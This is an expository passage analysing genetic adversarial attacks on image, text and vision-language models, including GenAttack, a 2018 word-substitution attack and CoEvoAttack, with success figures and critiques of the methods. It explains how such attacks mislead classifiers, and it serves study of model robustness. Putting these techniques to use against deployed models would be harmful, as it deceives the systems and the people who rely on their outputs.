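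Crossover loses less in a pixel attack than in a word attack, because a child that inherits half of a parent's helpful noise usually keeps roughly half of the benefit. Patches of neighbouring pixels that need to change in the same direction are an exception, because choosing each value separately breaks them up. GenAttack's coarse grid for ImageNet does keep small patches together.

Words also have to fit their neighbours. Suppose the original text contains "fast food" and one parent has "quick meal" instead. A child that takes one word from each will contain "quick food" or "fast meal". "Meal" passed the language model's check when it followed "quick", but the published attack doesn't repeat that check after crossover. The mutation that follows checks only the word it replaces.

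Crossover can also break the limit on word changes. Mixing two pictures that are both within 0.05 of the original at every value always gives a picture that is too. But if two nine-word sentences are within the limit with two changes each, and the changes are to different words, their child can inherit anywhere from none to four of them. It inherits three or four in 31% of cases, before mutation changes another word. Under the published rules, many candidates for short sentences must be over the limit after a few generations.

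Yoo and colleagues applied the rules on meaning to crossover. Their version checks each child against those rules and retries the crossover up to 20 times if the child fails. If every attempt fails, it uses a copy of one parent.

Crossover also has more varied texts to combine in the word attack, because most of the 60 texts have a real chance of being chosen as parents. If two candidates have target probabilities of 0.15 and 0.06, the word attack picks the better one 2.5 times as often as the other, while GenAttack's selection rule would pick it about 26,000 times as often.

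This gives crossover a bigger role in the text attack but doesn't show that it helps. Neither 2018 paper tests its attack without crossover, and removing crossover made no clear difference to the five-pixel attack or SA-MOO.

### Why word changes are easier to see

An image attack can combine thousands of small changes into a large effect. Suppose changing any one of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by a few levels lowers the score of the true class by 0.001. Changing all of them would then lower it by about 3, but no single pixel would look wrong. A nine-word sentence has only nine places to change, and each change replaces a whole word.

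A pixel can also change slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51 for example, but there are no intermediate steps between two words. A network turns words into vectors (lists of numbers), and an attacker could calculate a point 1% of the way from "good" to "decent", but no word has that vector. Meng and Wattenhofer give this as the main reason why methods for images don't carry over directly to text, since an arbitrary point in the input space is unlikely to be a valid word or sentence.

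Their own attack applies much of an image method to text. With full access to the network, it finds the shortest route from the text's internal vector to the boundary between classes, then picks the synonym that moves the text furthest along that route. It fooled two networks on 96% and 99% of film reviews while replacing only about 3% of the words. But readers would easily notice the change in one review, where it turned "save us from our boredom" into "preserve us from our ennui".

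A visible change doesn't always raise suspicion, though. Someone who reads "the plot is horrific" has no reason to think that the writer originally chose "terrible". Text attacks rely on plausible wording, while image attacks rely on small changes. Neither is guaranteed to work, and participants in Sen and colleagues' study noticed some changes that were within GenAttack's limit.

The usual measure for text, the number of words changed, also captures little about the size of each change. Replacing "good" with "decent" counts the same as replacing it with "bad", just as an L0 distance ignores how much a pixel changes. The word attack therefore needs its second limit, on the distance between word vectors, which chains of synonyms can get around.

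### Evolving images and text together

Some newer models take both pictures and text, so an attacker could try to evolve changes to both. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* with an attack called CoEvoAttack. It makes a model treat one object in a picture as another across four tasks: describing the picture, detecting objects, naming what is in a marked region and locating a named object.

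Suppose the attacker wants the model to see a dog as a cat. CoEvoAttack keeps two populations of nine:

- The text population holds vectors close to the model's vector for "dog". Fitness favours those that match the unaltered picture about as well as "dog" does, stay near "dog" and don't resemble "cat".
- The image population holds noise patterns that cover only the dog, with a limit of 32 levels out of 255. Fitness favours noise that makes the dog's internal representation more like "cat" and less like the nine text vectors.

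In both populations, the best third breed. Crossover blends two parents in random proportions instead of picking each value from one or the other, and mutation adds random noise. Before selection, the attack also moves each noise pattern a step along the gradient, so it needs full access to a model.

The text vectors affect the fitness of the noise, but their own fitness depends only on the unaltered picture. The two populations therefore don't really evolve together, despite the name. The attack alters only the picture. It never turns the vectors into words, and the text that a user would send stays the same.

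It's also unclear how much the text side evolves, because two of the three parts of its fitness function reach their best values when a vector is identical to "dog". Unless the penalty for resembling "cat" is large, selection mostly pulls the population back toward "dog", where it started.

Lin and colleagues tested each side separately on Florence-2, the model they used to make the pictures. The benchmark has 3,000 pictures.

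| Version | Average success over the four tasks | Success on all four at once |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on the object | 56.3% | 31.1% |
| With text evolution | 65.1% | 44.0% |
| With image evolution | 65.3% | 41.4% |
| With both | 69.8% | 44.3% |

Changing either the image or the text alone gives a large improvement. Changing both raises the average by another four or five points, but on the stricter measure it beats text evolution alone by only 0.3 points, or about nine pictures. The comparison lacks a version with random text vectors near "dog", which would show whether evolving the vectors matters.

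The same goes for the image population. Lin and colleagues prove that several random starting patterns are more likely than one to include a good one. If each has a 5% chance of being good, there is a 37% chance that at least one of nine is. The proof applies equally to running an ordinary gradient attack nine times, which their main comparisons don't test. Changing either population from nine to six or 15 lowered success on all four tasks by at most 1.4 points.

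The altered pictures also fooled models that the attack hadn't used. They succeeded on all four tasks 22.4% of the time on OFA and 51.0% of the time on UnifiedIO-2. The UnifiedIO-2 rate was higher than the rate on the model the attack was designed to fool. An older attack called CRAFT shows the same pattern, which suggests that UnifiedIO-2 is easier to mislead in this way.

*When Surfaces Lie* (2026) describes a genetic attack that is closer to the 2018 attacks because it doesn't use the target model's gradients. It too changes only the picture, adding wrinkles and evolving the few numbers that describe them. It scores each candidate on both its effect on the model and its resemblance to the original. When progress stalls, it replaces part of the population with new random candidates, whereas GenAttack responds by mutating less.

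An attack that alters both the image and the text using only queries would need both kinds of operator. Each candidate would contain noise and words. Projection would limit the noise, and a fixed list of substitutes for each original word would limit the word changes. Crossover could then cause a new problem, because a child that inherited the noise from one parent and the words from another could lose an effect that depended on the combination.
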